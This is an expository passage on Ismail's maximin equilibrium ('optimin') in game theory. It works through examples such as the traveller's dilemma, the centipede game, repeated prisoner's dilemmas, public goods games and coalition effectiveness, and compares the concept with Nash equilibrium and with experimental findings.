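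Later papers call the concept "optimin", a name that Ismail used in a 2020 conference paper, *One for All, All for One*. The word "equilibrium" usually implies that players have no reason to move, and the new name avoids this. The 2022 paper added a standard for judging solution concepts, called "super-Nash performance". A concept meets it if, for every Nash equilibrium of every game, it offers a profile that guarantees each player at least the equilibrium payoff when others deviate profitably, and if in at least one game it guarantees everyone strictly more. Optimin does so in the three-by-three game, where it guarantees each player 100, compared with an equilibrium payoff of 5.

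Ismail proposed this standard partly as a benchmark for AI systems in games where the players' interests are neither identical nor opposed. Two programs that always cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma get high payoffs when they play each other, but either would do badly against a program that defects, so the payoff from one pairing is a poor measure of performance. Ismail published the concept in *Super-Nash Performance* (*International Economic Review*, 2025).

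### Existence and the comparison with Nash equilibrium

Every finite game has a maximin equilibrium if the players consider only pure strategies. There are finitely many strategy profiles, so at least one must have an undominated list of values. A Nash equilibrium in pure strategies may not exist, as Matching Pennies shows. With only pure strategies, changing the payoffs does not change the maximin equilibria as long as each player still ranks the outcomes the same way.

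With mixed strategies there are infinitely many profiles, so Ismail has to rule out that values keep rising towards a limit that no profile reaches. A strictly profitable deviation remains profitable if the profile changes by a small enough amount, so profiles close to x can't have values much above those of x. This property, called upper semicontinuity, ensures that a maximum exists. Among the profiles that give player 1 the highest value, there is one that gives player 2 the highest value, and no other profile can Pareto-dominate it.

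In two-player zero-sum games, maximin equilibria are pairs of maximin strategies. Any deviation that hurts one player benefits the other, so excluding unprofitable deviations does not change a player's worst case. The worst-case value again depends only on the player's own strategy, and each player can maximise it separately.

This holds even where there is no Nash equilibrium. Ismail takes an example from Aumann and Maschler, in which the numbers are Row's payoffs and Column receives the negative of each:

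| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0 | 2 |
| **Down** | 3 | 1 |

If the players can't randomise, Up guarantees Row a payoff of 0 and Down guarantees 1. Left guarantees Column a payoff of −3 and Right guarantees −2. The maximin equilibrium is therefore Down and Right, with values (1, −2), although Row would gain by switching to Up. If the players can randomise, Row plays each action half the time and Column plays Left a quarter of the time. The values are then (1.5, −1.5), as the minimax theorem requires.

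The main theorem concerns Nash equilibrium in games of any kind. For every Nash equilibrium q, some maximin equilibrium guarantees every player at least what q pays. To see why, collect all the profiles p with

vᵢ(p) ≥ uᵢ(q) for every player i.

The collection contains q itself, because no player has a profitable deviation from q and its values equal its payoffs. The profile in the collection with the highest sum of values is a maximin equilibrium. If another profile Pareto-dominated it in values, that profile would also belong to the collection and have a higher sum, which is impossible.

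A Nash equilibrium q also can't Pareto-dominate a maximin equilibrium p in payoffs. If it did, v(q) = u(q) would be at least as high as u(p) for every player and higher for at least one. Since u(p) is never below v(p), the values of q would dominate those of p, and p would not be a maximin equilibrium.

The unprofitable game with actions T, B, L and R shows that the improvement can be strict. Its only Nash equilibrium gives each player 3, and so does a pair of maximin strategies. Suppose Row uses the maximin strategy, playing T with probability 3/4, while Column uses the equilibrium strategy, playing L and R with equal probability. Row gets 3 from either action and has no profitable deviation, so Column's worst-case value is its current payoff, 3.5. Column would gain by playing L more often, but Row's worst-case value is still 3 because Row gets 3 however Column mixes L and R. This profile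 is a maximin equilibrium, but the Nash equilibrium and the pair of maximin strategies are not.

The theorem promises one suitable maximin equilibrium for each Nash equilibrium. It does not promise that all of them are better. Ismail gives a game with two:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 6, 8 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 8, 6 | 1, 7 |

The profile (B, D) is a Nash equilibrium with values (1, 7). The profile (A, C) has values (6, 6), where Column's value is 6 because Row would gain by moving to B, which would leave Column with 6. Neither pair of values dominates the other, since Row is guaranteed more at (A, C) and Column more at (B, D). The maximin equilibrium that matches the Nash equilibrium here is the Nash equilibrium itself.

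In constant-sum games with any number of players, every Nash equilibrium is a maximin equilibrium. The players' values at any profile add up to at most the constant, and at a Nash equilibrium they add up to exactly the constant, so no other profile can dominate the equilibrium.

Adding the previous section's dummy player, whose payoff balances the other two, makes the three-by-three game zero-sum and gives Bottom and Right values of (5, 5, −10). Top and Left can no longer dominate them, because the dummy receives −200 there. Awkwardly, the equilibrium that gives the real players 5 each is now a solution too, even though their own choices and payoffs haven't changed. This happens because the Pareto comparison includes every player's guarantee, even that of a player with no decision to make.

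### The traveller's dilemma

Two travellers have lost identical pieces of luggage, and the airline asks each to name a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100. If they name the same number, both receive it. Otherwise, the traveller who named the lower number receives that number plus a reward r, and the other receives the lower number minus a penalty of r. In the original game r is 2, so if one names 100 and the other 99, they receive 97 and 101 respectively.

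Each traveller wants to undercut the other slightly. The best reply to 100 is 99, the best reply to 99 is 98, and so on down. Brandenburger (2007) recounts in *Traveler's Dilemma and a new kind of formal reasoning in game theory* that Kaushik Basu designed the game so that its only Nash equilibrium is for both to name 2. It is the only equilibrium for every r above 1.

Consider the agreement that both name 100. A traveller who names a lower number k instead receives k + r, which is a gain only if k + r is more than 100. For a whole-number r, the lowest such k is 101 − r. The traveller who kept the agreement then receives k − r, so the worst-case value is

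(101 − r) − r = 101 − 2r.

A player could name 2 and leave the other with almost nothing, but when r is small the deviator would lose nearly the whole 100. The value of both naming 2 is always 2, because neither player can profit by deviating from a Nash equilibrium.

| Reward r | Value of both naming 100 | Value of both naming 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97 | 2 |
| 10 | 81 | 2 |
| 25 | 51 | 2 |
| 49 | 3 | 2 |
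| 50 | 1 | 2 |

Both players naming 100 is a maximin equilibrium when r is at most 49, and both naming 2 is one when r is at least 50. With a different lowest and highest allowed number, the switch happens when r is about half the difference between them.

Ismail describes this as a change from one unique solution to another, which is true only if one compares just the agreements that treat both travellers alike. The solution is unique at r = 2, but from r = 3 the agreement that one traveller names 100 and the other 99 also survives. At r = 3 its values are 96 for the traveller who names 100 and 91 for the other, compared with 95 each if both name 100, so neither agreement dominates the other. The unequal agreement still survives at r = 50.

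In experiments, people respond to r in a similar way. Capra and colleagues found in 1999 that, over repeated play, choices moved towards the Nash equilibrium when the reward was high and towards the opposite extreme when it was low. Goeree and Holt found in 2001 that 80% of subjects chose the equilibrium number when the reward was high, while about the same share chose the highest number when it was low. Rubinstein reported in 2007 on 2,985 people who answered a version with a small reward online, without payment; 55% chose the highest number and 13% chose the equilibrium number.

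Nash equilibrium can't account for this pattern because it makes the same prediction for every r. Maximin equilibrium correctly predicts that players name lower numbers as r rises. The data are weaker evidence that people reason about worst cases. A player who expected most people to name high numbers, with some scatter, would also name a lower number as r rose, because being undercut would carry a larger penalty. Maximin equilibrium doesn't explain why nearly a third of Rubinstein's respondents chose neither extreme, since its prediction jumps from one extreme to the other.

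The results show why someone might ignore the equilibrium. If a population divided in Rubinstein's proportions played Basu's version with r = 2, naming 100 would earn more than 55 on average, and naming 2 would earn less than 4. But naming 99 would earn slightly more than naming 100, and every agreement of this kind has the same problem.

### Why keep an agreement that it pays to break?

Ismail calculates the payoff Alfa is guaranteed by keeping the agreement, but this does not show that keeping it is Alfa's best choice. In the three-by-three game, Top guarantees Row 100, but Row can get 105 if Column stays at Left.

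Ismail replies that Row can't be sure Column will stay. If Row moves to Middle and Column moves to Center, both get 95, which is less than Row would have got by keeping the agreement. Column faces the same risk, so it seems neither would move.

This is not enough to make Top the best choice. Suppose Row thinks that Column will move to Center with probability p and otherwise stay at Left. Top then gives Row 100, Middle gives 105 − 10p, and Bottom gives 210p. Middle is better than Top if p is below 1/2, and Bottom is better than Top if p is above 10/21, or about 0.476. Whatever p is, at least one of them beats Top. Row can even do better without any estimate of p, by playing Middle with probability 0.955 and Bottom with probability 0.045:

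| Row's strategy | Against Left | Against Center | Against Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Middle 95.5%, Bottom 4.5% | 100.275 | 100.175 | 0.225 |

The mixture gives Row a higher expected payoff than the agreed strategy whatever Column does, so the agreement requires Row to play a strictly dominated strategy. The agreement also requires this in the game with A, B, C and D, where the pure strategy B gives Row more than A in both columns.

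The gain from the mixture is tiny, and a slight preference for keeping one's word would outweigh it. But the pure version of the concept ignores the size of the temptation because it uses only rankings. If 209 replaces 105 in both players' payoffs, Top and Left are still the only maximin equilibrium, even though each player could now more than double their payoff by deviating.

Ismail answers more generally that players care about payoffs and don't benefit merely because an opponent won't deviate. Ismail compares choosing a Nash equilibrium to taking a sure but very low prize over a gamble that would pay far more in every possible case. This is a persuasive reason for both players to prefer Top and Left to Bottom and Right. But Row, deciding alone, chooses among Top, Middle and Bottom, not between agreements. Following Aumann, Ismail notes that when Beta agrees to something, Alfa learns only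 that Beta wants Alfa to keep to it, which Beta would want whether or not Beta intended to do the same.

Players also need to settle on the same equilibrium. In the battle of the sexes, two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other opera. Going together to either is a maximin equilibrium. If each plays their part of the equilibrium they prefer, they end up apart, which both like least. An ordinary maximin strategy doesn't have this problem, because each player can calculate and use it alone.

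Misyak and Chater's theory of virtual bargaining also starts from imagined agreements, with players choosing what they would agree to if they could bargain openly. Radzvilas (2016), in *Hypothetical Bargaining and the Equilibrium Selection Problem in Non-Cooperative Games*, objects that their formal model needs a single outcome that would follow if bargaining failed, which games with several Nash equilibria don't have. Worst-case values don't require one, since each agreement has its own guarantee, but they leave the choice between football and opera open.

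### Which deviations to fear

A deviation counts as profitable if the player who makes it gains when everyone else keeps to the agreement. But Column may not expect Row to keep to it, since Row would gain 5 by moving from Top to Middle. If Column suspects that Row will do so, Column's best choice is Right, which would give Column 210. If Row instead stays at Top, both get 0. Row's guarantee of 100 therefore fails against an opponent who is neither spiteful nor careless but has considered Row's own incentive to deviate.

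Ismail assumes that the players are "individually rational", meaning that they never make an unprofitable deviation, and that this is common knowledge, so Column can't play Right. But under this assumption Column can believe that Row will play Middle and yet can't act on that belief. Ismail also points out that the same method can be applied with stronger or weaker assumptions, which can differ between players. But adding Right to the deviations that Row fears would reduce the value of Top and Left to 0 for Row, and the result that made the concept attractive would be lost.

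Excluding deviations that hurt the deviator solves the problem with trick, the extra action that earns its user 0 and costs the other player a cent. Ismail shows that if the players use only pure strategies, adding actions whose outcomes every player ranks below all the original outcomes never changes the maximin equilibria. In March 2014, Ismail argued the same for mixed strategies, because a rational opponent who expects a good payoff would not switch to trick.

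That is true of an outright switch, but a player can also mix trick with a profitable action. In the profile with values (3, 3.5), Row plays T three quarters of the time and Column tosses a coin. Playing L alone would give Column 4.5, so Column could play L with probability just above 7/9 and trick otherwise, and still get slightly more than 3.5. This mixture counts as a deviation because it is profitable overall, and it reduces the profile's values to about (2.3, 3.5), which no longer dominate the Nash equilibrium's (3, 3). Column has no reason to include trick, since playing L all the time would earn more. Requiring the deviator to choose a best reply would exclude such mixtures, but the definition requires only some gain.

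The opposite worry is that the definition ignores deviations that harm the other player but leave the deviator's own payoff unchanged. Suppose Column gets 1 from both L and R, while Row chooses between T and B. T gives Row 10 against L and 0 against R, and B always gives Row 5. The profile (T, L) has worst-case values of (10, 1) and is the only maximin equilibrium in pure strategies. But Column has no reason to prefer L to R, so a cautious Row would surely choose B. If Column got one cent more from R, Row's value at (T, L) would drop from 10 to 0.

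Ismail himself used deviations that don't lower the deviating player's payoff to criticise Nash equilibrium. In a three-player game from the October 2014 paper, the only equilibrium gives the third player, Juliet, about 2.39. Alfa and Beta can each switch to another action without lowering their own payoff. If both switch, their payoffs rise from about 0.71 and 2.12 to about 3.68 and 5.36, and Juliet's falls to 2.32. Ismail concludes that the equilibrium is fragile. Yet its worst-case value to Juliet is still 2.39, because neither switch is strictly profitable on its own.

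The definition leaves out such deviations because counting them would often make a mixed equilibrium guarantee less than its payoff. Players in a mixed equilibrium are indifferent between the actions they randomise over, so they can always change the probabilities without lowering their own payoffs. In the coin-tossing equilibrium of the game with T, B, L and R, Row's value would fall from 3 to 2, since Column could always play R. The proof that some maximin equilibrium guarantees at least every Nash payoff would then fail at its first step, which sets the values of a Nash equilibrium equal to its payoffs.

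## Maximin equilibrium in sequential games

Ismail's definition of maximin equilibrium compares complete plans, so it applies to any game tree we can turn into a table. But it doesn't specify what players should do after a move that nobody planned, the problem that led Selten to subgame perfection. In *Super-Nash performance in games*, Ismail (2023) leaves an extension designed for trees to later research.

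There are two obvious ways to define maximin equilibrium for sequential games. We could require a profile to be a maximin equilibrium in every subgame, as Selten did for Nash equilibrium. Or we could give each information set its own agent, who receives the player's payoff but controls only that decision. Either definition can give different answers from those we get from the payoff table, even in very small games.

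### Whole plans in the entry game

These are the worst-case values in the entry game when each firm chooses a pure plan:

| | Fight if entry occurs | Accommodate if entry occurs |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay out** | 0, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Enter** | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |

Only one cell differs from the payoff table, where staying out always gives (0, 2). If the entrant plans to stay out and the incumbent plans to accommodate, the entrant would gain by entering, and the incumbent would then get 1 instead of 2. The incumbent's worst-case value is therefore 1. If the incumbent plans to fight, the entrant would lose by entering, so the incumbent's worst-case value is 2.

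The values (0, 2) and (1, 1) dominate those of the other two cells but not each other, so the game has two pure maximin equilibria. In one, the entrant enters and the incumbent accommodates. In the other, the entrant stays out because the incumbent threatens to fight, although the incumbent would not want to carry out the threat. Mixed strategies add only equilibria with a weaker form of this threat, in which the incumbent plans to fight with probability at least 1/2. The maximin equilibria of this game are exactly its Nash equilibria.

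The threat survives because the definition excludes entry as an unprofitable deviation. Entry is unprofitable only if the incumbent fights, and the definition includes no test of whether it would. An incumbent that kept to its plan after an unexpected entry would get −1, not its worst-case value of 2. In Sakos's game, the threat to answer X with B survives in the same way, giving an equilibrium with values (2, 3) alongside the subgame-perfect equilibrium with values (3, 2).

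Pareto comparison can remove an empty threat, but only if the payoffs happen to allow it. If the incumbent's payoff from sharing the market were 2 instead of 1, entry and accommodation would have values of (1, 2), which dominate (0, 2). In the original game, the incumbent prefers having the market to itself, so the comparison does not remove the threat.

### The centipede game

Robert Rosenthal introduced the centipede game in 1981. Two players alternate turns. On each turn, a player either takes the larger share of a pile of money, which ends the game, or passes, which makes the pile grow. The four-move version below uses the dollar payoffs from the laboratory experiment in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1992).

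```
Player 1 ── pass ── Player 2 ── pass ── Player 1 ── pass ── Player 2 ── pass ── (6.40, 1.60)
   │                   │                   │                   │
  take                take                take                take
   │                   │                   │                   │
(0.40, 0.10)        (0.20, 0.80)        (1.60, 0.40)        (0.80, 3.20)
```

At the last move, player 2 gets $3.20 by taking and $1.60 by passing. Player 1 expects player 2 to take there, and so takes at the third move for $1.60 instead of passing for $0.80. By the same reasoning, player 2 takes at the second move for $0.80 instead of passing for $0.40, and player 1 takes at the first move for $0.40 instead of passing for $0.20. In the subgame-perfect equilibrium, both players plan to take at every opportunity, so the game ends at the first move, with $0.40 for player 1 and $0.10 for player 2.

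For the worst-case values, we need only the move at which each player first plans to take:

| | Player 2 takes at move 2 | Player 2 takes at move 4 | Player 2 always passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 takes at move 1** | 0.40, 0.10 | 0.40, 0.10 | 0.40, 0.10 |
| **Player 1 takes at move 3** | 0.20, 0.10 | 0.20, 0.40 | 0.20, 0.40 |
| **Player 1 always passes** | 0.20, 0.10 | 0.80, 0.40 | 0.80, 1.60 |

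Suppose both players plan to pass every time. Player 1 would get 6.40, the highest payoff in the game, so player 1 has no reason to deviate. Player 2 would gain by taking at move 4, which would leave player 1 with 0.80. Taking at move 2 would leave player 1 with only 0.20, but player 1 can ignore that possibility because it would reduce player 2's payoff from 1.60 to 0.80. The values are therefore (0.80, 1.60), compared with (0.40, 0.10) for taking at once. These values dominate those of every other cell, so always passing is the only maximin equilibrium in pure plans.

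Ismail finds the same for a version by Aumann with an even number m of moves. Always passing guarantees the players m − 1 and m + 1, and it is the only solution when there are at least four moves. The guarantees rise from 3 and 5 with four moves to 7 and 9 with eight, so players in a longer game can better tolerate a defection at the end.

This calculation leaves out randomised strategies, which Ismail's definition allows. Including them lowers the values of always passing to (0.40, 1.60). Starting from the plan to always pass, player 2 could take at move 2 with probability just under 2/3 and at move 4 otherwise. This deviation is profitable because it earns player 2 slightly more than 1.60 on average, and it leaves player 1 with only about 0.40. The new values still dominate (0.40, 0.10), so taking at once still fails the test.

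But always passing is now not a maximin equilibrium either, because another profile gives both players higher values. Suppose player 1 always passes, while player 2 passes at move 2 and takes at move 4 with probability 6/7. Player 1 expects 6/7 × 0.80 + 1/7 × 6.40 = 1.60 from passing at move 3, the same as from taking. Player 1 therefore has no profitable deviation, so player 2's value is the expected payoff, about 2.97. Player 1's value is only about 0.74, because player 2 has profitable deviations that include a small probability of taking at move 2.

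This profile is itself a maximin equilibrium, because no other profile gives player 2 as high a value. If player 2 took at move 4 any more often, player 1 would gain by taking at move 3, and player 2 would be left with 0.40. So in this solution both players still pass at the first three moves, but player 2 now passes at move 4 only one time in seven.

### Requiring the test in every subgame

In the entry game, requiring a maximin equilibrium in every subgame rules out the incumbent's empty threat to fight. After entry, only the incumbent moves. Accommodating has values of (1, 1) and fighting has values of (−1, −1), so the incumbent accommodates in any maximin equilibrium of this subgame. Of the profiles in which the incumbent accommodates, only the one in which the entrant enters is also a maximin equilibrium of the whole game.

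This reasoning applies whenever only one player still has a move. If that player plans any action other than the best one, switching to the best one is a profitable deviation, so the other player's worst-case value is at most what the other player would get from that best action. The mover's own value is lower. The best action therefore dominates, and except when there are ties, maximin equilibrium and subgame perfection select the same last move.

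In the centipede game, no pure profile is a maximin equilibrium of both the whole game and its last subgame. In that subgame, player 2 chooses at move 4 between taking, with values of (0.80, 3.20), and passing, with values of (0.80, 1.60). Passing is not a maximin equilibrium of the subgame, but the only pure maximin equilibrium of the whole game has player 2 pass at move 4.

Working backwards shows where the conflict starts, and that randomising doesn't remove it:

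1. At move 4, player 2 must take for certain.
2. In the subgame that starts at move 3, player 1 must then also take for certain. This has values of (1.60, 0.40), and any chance of passing lowers player 1's value without raising player 2's.
3. In the subgame that starts at move 2, player 2's best option is now to take, with values of (0.20, 0.80). Always passing has pure values of (0.80, 1.60) in this subgame, and the mixture with probability 6/7 has values of about (0.74, 2.97) even against mixed deviations. Either way, taking fails the test.

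The definitions therefore imply that no profile of the centipede game, pure or mixed, is a maximin equilibrium in every subgame. A subgame-perfect equilibrium, by contrast, exists in every finite game with perfect recall.

Subgame perfection avoids the conflict because a Nash equilibrium only has to withstand deviations from itself, whereas a maximin equilibrium must also be compared with every other profile, including those that rely on actions the players would not choose later. At move 2, the relevant comparison is with always passing, even though player 2 would not pass at move 4.

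One could drop such profiles from the comparison by solving the last subgame, fixing that solution, and comparing only the options that remain at the move before. But in a game of perfect information, each step leaves one player making one choice, and we have just seen that the comparison then selects the best action. The result is the subgame-perfect equilibrium, with player 1 taking 40 cents at the first move. This version can differ from subgame perfection only if some players move without seeing each other's choices, and even then it need not. In a prisoner's dilemma played a fixed number of times, mutual defection is the only maximin equilibrium of the last round, so the same procedure leads to defection in every round.

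Players might instead recalculate the maximin equilibrium at each move. If they use only pure plans, they would pass at moves 1 and 2. At move 3, taking has values of (1.60, 0.40) and always passing has (0.80, 1.60), so both are solutions. At move 4, player 2 would take. Ismail uses this kind of recalculation to explain why players cooperate less as a game goes on.

That explanation works only if players don't foresee their own or each other's recalculations. If player 1 knows that player 2 will take at move 4, player 1 should take at move 3, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier move, back to the first. An ordinary maximin player has a similar difficulty when a later worst case overturns a plan. The cause there was a lost hedge, whereas here player 2 finds at move 4 that keeping the agreement costs $1.60.

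Ismail observes that solutions found from the table seem to reflect forward induction more than backward induction. Forward induction means treating a player's earlier moves as evidence of what that player intends to do next. In the centipede game, player 2 gives up 80 cents by passing at move 2, which makes sense only if player 2 expects player 1 to pass as well. Player 1 can infer little from this pass about move 4, since player 2 would also pass at move 2 if they planned to take the $3.20.

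### A separate agent at each information set

Selten's 1975 paper used separate agents to study small mistakes, since a player's mistake at one information set need not make a mistake at another more likely. For maximin equilibrium, using separate agents changes which deviations a player must guard against. In the entry game, each firm has only one information set, so separate agents make no difference and the empty threat is still a solution.

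The centipede game has four agents. If all of them plan to pass, only the agent at move 4 would gain by changing its action. Player 1's agents therefore have a value of 0.80 and player 2's agents a value of 1.60, the same as with pure whole plans. Random deviations no longer reduce player 1's value to 0.40, because the deviation that did so combined a change at move 2 with a profitable one at move 4, and the agent at move 2 would lose by making its change alone.

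This is reasonable if the two decisions are independent, for instance if different employees of a firm make them. But a single person can plan both moves together, and a cautious opponent should allow for that. Dividing a player into agents also makes each agent guard against the same player's later agents, as though they were strangers.

It also does not solve the problem of the last subgame. All four agents passing is a maximin equilibrium in pure actions, even though the last agent would double its payoff by taking. If the agents can randomise, the profile in which the last agent takes with probability 6/7 again does better, with values of 0.80 for player 1's agents and about 2.97 for player 2's, but the last agent would still gain by taking for certain.

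### Repeated games

When applied to whole plans, the definition can also support cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times. In each round, the players again get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. In every Nash equilibrium, both players defect in every round.

Ismail considers 100 rounds and the strategy tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move. Two players who use it get 300 each. An opponent can gain by defecting in the last round, when it is too late to retaliate, and Ismail concludes that tit-for-tat guarantees 99 × 3 = 297. Defecting in every round would guarantee only 100.

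The true guarantee is slightly lower. An opponent can defect in round 98, cooperate in round 99 while tit-for-tat retaliates, and defect again in round 100. The opponent then gets 5 + 0 + 5 = 10 in those rounds instead of 9. The player using tit-for-tat gets 0 + 5 + 0 = 5, which brings that player's total to 296.

The missing point matters because grim trigger guarantees 297. A grim-trigger player cooperates until the opponent defects and then defects for the rest of the game. The only profitable pure deviation against this strategy is to defect in the last round. The values of two grim-trigger players, (297, 297), dominate the (296, 296) of two tit-for-tat players, so tit-for-tat is not a maximin equilibrium in pure plans with these payoffs.

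The general conditions in Ismail's longer treatment also rule this case out. Let R be the reward for mutual cooperation, T the temptation payoff of a lone defector, and 0 the payoff of a lone cooperator. Tit-for-tat needs 3R ≥ 2T to make defect–cooperate–defect unprofitable, but here 3R is 9 and 2T is 10. Grim trigger needs only 2R ≥ T.

Mixed deviations lower both guarantees to about 295. Against either strategy, an opponent can finish at most 5 points ahead, so an opponent who averages just over 300 must leave the player with just over 295. That is still almost three times what constant defection yields.

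Public goods games extend the idea to larger groups. Suppose four people each have $10 per round and decide how much to put into a common pot. Everyone then receives 50 cents for each dollar in the pot, whoever contributed it. Contributing a dollar therefore costs a person a net 50 cents but yields the group $2. In the subgame-perfect equilibrium, nobody contributes and each person gets $10 per round, although each would get $20 if everyone contributed everything.

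Ismail studies the plan of contributing everything until someone else contributes less, then contributing nothing. With a return of 50 cents, breaking the plan pays only in the last round, when a lone free-rider gets $25 instead of $20. In the worst case, all three other players free-ride in that round, and the remaining contributor gets back $5. Over ten rounds, the plan therefore guarantees 9 × 20 + 5 = $185.

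The table gives the guarantee for other returns and lengths, considering only pure deviations.

| Return on each dollar | 1 round | 5 rounds | 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.33, conditional plan | $3.30 | $49.70 | $115.70 |
| $0.50, conditional plan | $5.00 | $85.00 | $185.00 |
| $0.75, conditional plan | $7.50 | $127.50 | $277.50 |
| Any of these, nobody contributes | $10.00 | $50.00 | $100.00 |

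With a return of 33 cents, free-riding is already profitable when three rounds are left, and the conditional plan guarantees more than universal free-riding only if the game has at least six rounds. Ismail puts this threshold at 14 rounds, but the payoffs imply six.

The conditional plan guarantees more than free-riding, so universal free-riding is not a maximin equilibrium. The conditional plan may not be one either, because some other plan might guarantee everyone more, just as grim trigger guarantees more than tit-for-tat.

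### What people do in experiments

McKelvey and Palfrey had people play the centipede game for money. The standard equilibrium concepts all predict that the first player will take at once, but this did not happen. Later experimenters varied the payoffs. In some versions the pile grows, and in others the total stays constant and passing only changes who can take the larger share.

Ismail summarises these experiments, including Fey and colleagues' 1996 work and a 2016 review by Krockow, Colman and Pulford of almost all the published studies. On average, people cooperate most when the total payoff grows and play closest to the equilibrium when it is constant. Maximin equilibrium predicts a difference in this direction. With a constant total, it reduces to ordinary maximin play, so player 1 should take at the first move.

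The exact prediction for growing piles fits the evidence less well. In pure plans, both players should pass to the end, yet cooperation tends to decline as the game goes on. Experience also seems to matter. *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015) had subjects play ten rounds of each version on computers, with anonymous partners who changed each round, and found somewhat faster unravelling towards subgame-perfect play. The worst-case values are the same in the tenth round as in the first, so they do not explain this.

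For the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, Ismail relies on the 2017 analysis by Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, which covers many earlier experiments. People cooperate more at the start when the game has more rounds, and less as the end approaches. The first pattern matches the guarantees, which grow by 3 with each extra round of cooperation but by only 1 with each extra round of defection. The guarantees can explain the second pattern only if players recalculate them during play. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, grim trigger guarantees 3 when two rounds are left, while defection guarantees 2. Defection guarantees more only in the last round, so any earlier decline in cooperation needs another explanation.

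Public goods experiments show similar patterns. According to Ismail, people contribute more when the return on each dollar is high or when they can talk beforehand, contribute less as the end approaches, and start contributing again if the experimenter restarts the game. The table above reproduces the effect of the return, and restarting the game moves the group from the "1 round" column back to the "10 rounds" column. Talking would help people agree on a conditional plan, though it could also help by making them like or trust each other.

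The abstract of *Super-Nash Performance* says only that the concept matches "the direction of non-Nash deviations" in such games. This describes the evidence fairly, but predicting the correct direction is a weak test if several other theories also pass it.

### Altruism, reputation and error

In the four-move centipede game, a selfish player needs very little encouragement to pass. At move 3, player 1 can take 1.60 or pass, which yields 0.80 if player 2 takes and 6.40 if player 2 passes. If q is the probability that player 2 passes, passing is at least as good when

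0.80 + 5.60q ≥ 1.60,

or q ≥ 1/7. The same threshold applies at the first two moves if the player plans to take at the next opportunity. Anything that makes people think there is a one-in-seven chance of another pass can therefore keep the game going.

Altruism is one possibility. A player who cares enough about the other player's payoff, or about the total, will pass even at move 4, where passing costs player 2 $1.60 and gives player 1 an extra $5.60. The economics teaching site EconPort notes that selfish players who believe some others are altruists have an incentive to imitate them. Passing therefore becomes much more common even if there are only a few altruists, or if players merely share a belief that some exist.

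Suppose 5% of the people in player 2's role are altruists who always pass, everyone else is selfish, and everyone knows this. In equilibrium, player 1 passes at move 1. At move 2, the altruists and 6/19 of the selfish players pass, so 35% pass in total. One in seven of those who pass is an altruist, which makes player 1 indifferent between passing and ending the game at move 3. Player 1 passes there with probability 1/7, which makes selfish players indifferent at move 2. The game ends at move 2 in 65% of cases, ends at move 3 in 30%, and reaches move 4 in 5%.

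This model explains why people pass at first and why they pass less later, without having anyone change their mind during play. It also gives players a reason to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma until near the end, as David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982. Its weakness is its flexibility, since the experimenter cannot see the share of altruists directly, and a different kind of unusual player could lead to different behaviour.

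Errors can have the same effect. EconPort mentions subjects who experiment with different strategies or press the wrong key. If player 2 passes by mistake one time in seven at move 4, player 1 loses nothing on average by passing at move 3. Some people may also not have worked out the backward argument, or may doubt that their partner has. Errors and incomplete reasoning explain the replication more easily than reputation does, because practice should reduce them. But a selfish player who has met few altruists in earlier rounds might also stop expecting them, so the effect of experience doesn't rule out reputation.

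Each of these explanations can predict less passing when the total is constant, as maximin equilibrium does, so comparing growing and constant totals doesn't separate them well. With a constant total, passing adds nothing for an altruist to share, and a reputation for passing is worth less. Mistakes by the other player may also bring smaller gains.

A better test would change a payoff that only some of the theories depend on. Suppose player 1 lost $5, instead of getting 20 cents, when player 2 takes at move 2. In pure plans, always passing would still have values of (0.80, 1.60) and be the only maximin equilibrium, because taking at move 2 is not a profitable deviation from it. But a player 1 who planned to take at move 3 would need to be about 82% sure that player 2 would pass at move 2, compared with 14% in the original game. If people then stopped passing at the first move, beliefs about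 altruists or mistakes could explain the change, but the pure version of maximin equilibrium could not. The mixed version would also allow for some change, since player 2 could profit overall from a deviation that includes taking at move 2.

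## What coalitions can guarantee and what they can threaten

So far, players have deviated without consulting one another, even when several broke an agreement at once. Ismail (2018), in *The strategy of conflict and cooperation*, draws attention to a little-known part of von Neumann's 1928 paper, where von Neumann described a maximin solution for a three-player zero-sum game. He then pointed out that any two of the players can upset this solution by joining forces to their mutual benefit, and that more players bring more such opportunities. He concluded that "a satisfactory general theory is as yet lacking". The mathematician Kurt Gödel, who discussed the problem with him, wrote in his notes that games with more than two players do not always have a reasonable statistical system of play.

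A game from von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book shows the difficulty. Three players each secretly name one of the other two. If two of them name each other, the third pays them $3, which they split equally. Otherwise no one pays anything. The stakes here are three times those in the book.

A player acting alone can guarantee only −$3, because no strategy can stop the other two from naming each other. Every strategy is therefore a maximin strategy. But two players who agree to name each other guarantee themselves $1.50 each. Their coalition is also a threat to the third player, who loses $3.

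### Effectiveness

Game theorists define what a coalition can guarantee in two ways, which correspond to a single player's maximin and minimax values. Both definitions apply to a list of payoffs, one for each member.

- The coalition is α-effective for the list if it has a joint strategy that gives every member at least the listed payoff, whatever the outsiders do.
- The coalition is β-effective for the list if, for every joint strategy of the outsiders, it has a reply that gives every member at least the listed payoff.

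An α-effective coalition is also β-effective, since it can reply with the same strategy whatever the other players do. The converse can fail even if everyone can randomise. Suppose players 1 and 2 jointly choose T or B, while player 3 chooses L or R at the same time. The table lists the payoffs of players 1 and 2.

| | Player 3 chooses L | Player 3 chooses R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 0, 2 | 2, 2 |
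| **B** | 2, 2 | 2, 0 |

If the coalition plays T with probability p, player 1 expects only 2 − 2p against L, and player 2 only 2p against R. The coalition can therefore guarantee both members at most 1 each, at p = 1/2. If it knows that player 3 chooses L with probability q, it can set p = 1 − q, which gives each member 2 − 2q(1 − q). This is always at least 1.5, so the coalition is β-effective for 1.5 each but α-effective for only 1 each.

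Because the coalition has two payoffs to protect, the minimax theorem doesn't eliminate the gap. If the coalition commits first, it must protect player 1 against L and player 2 against R, even though player 3 can choose only one of these moves.

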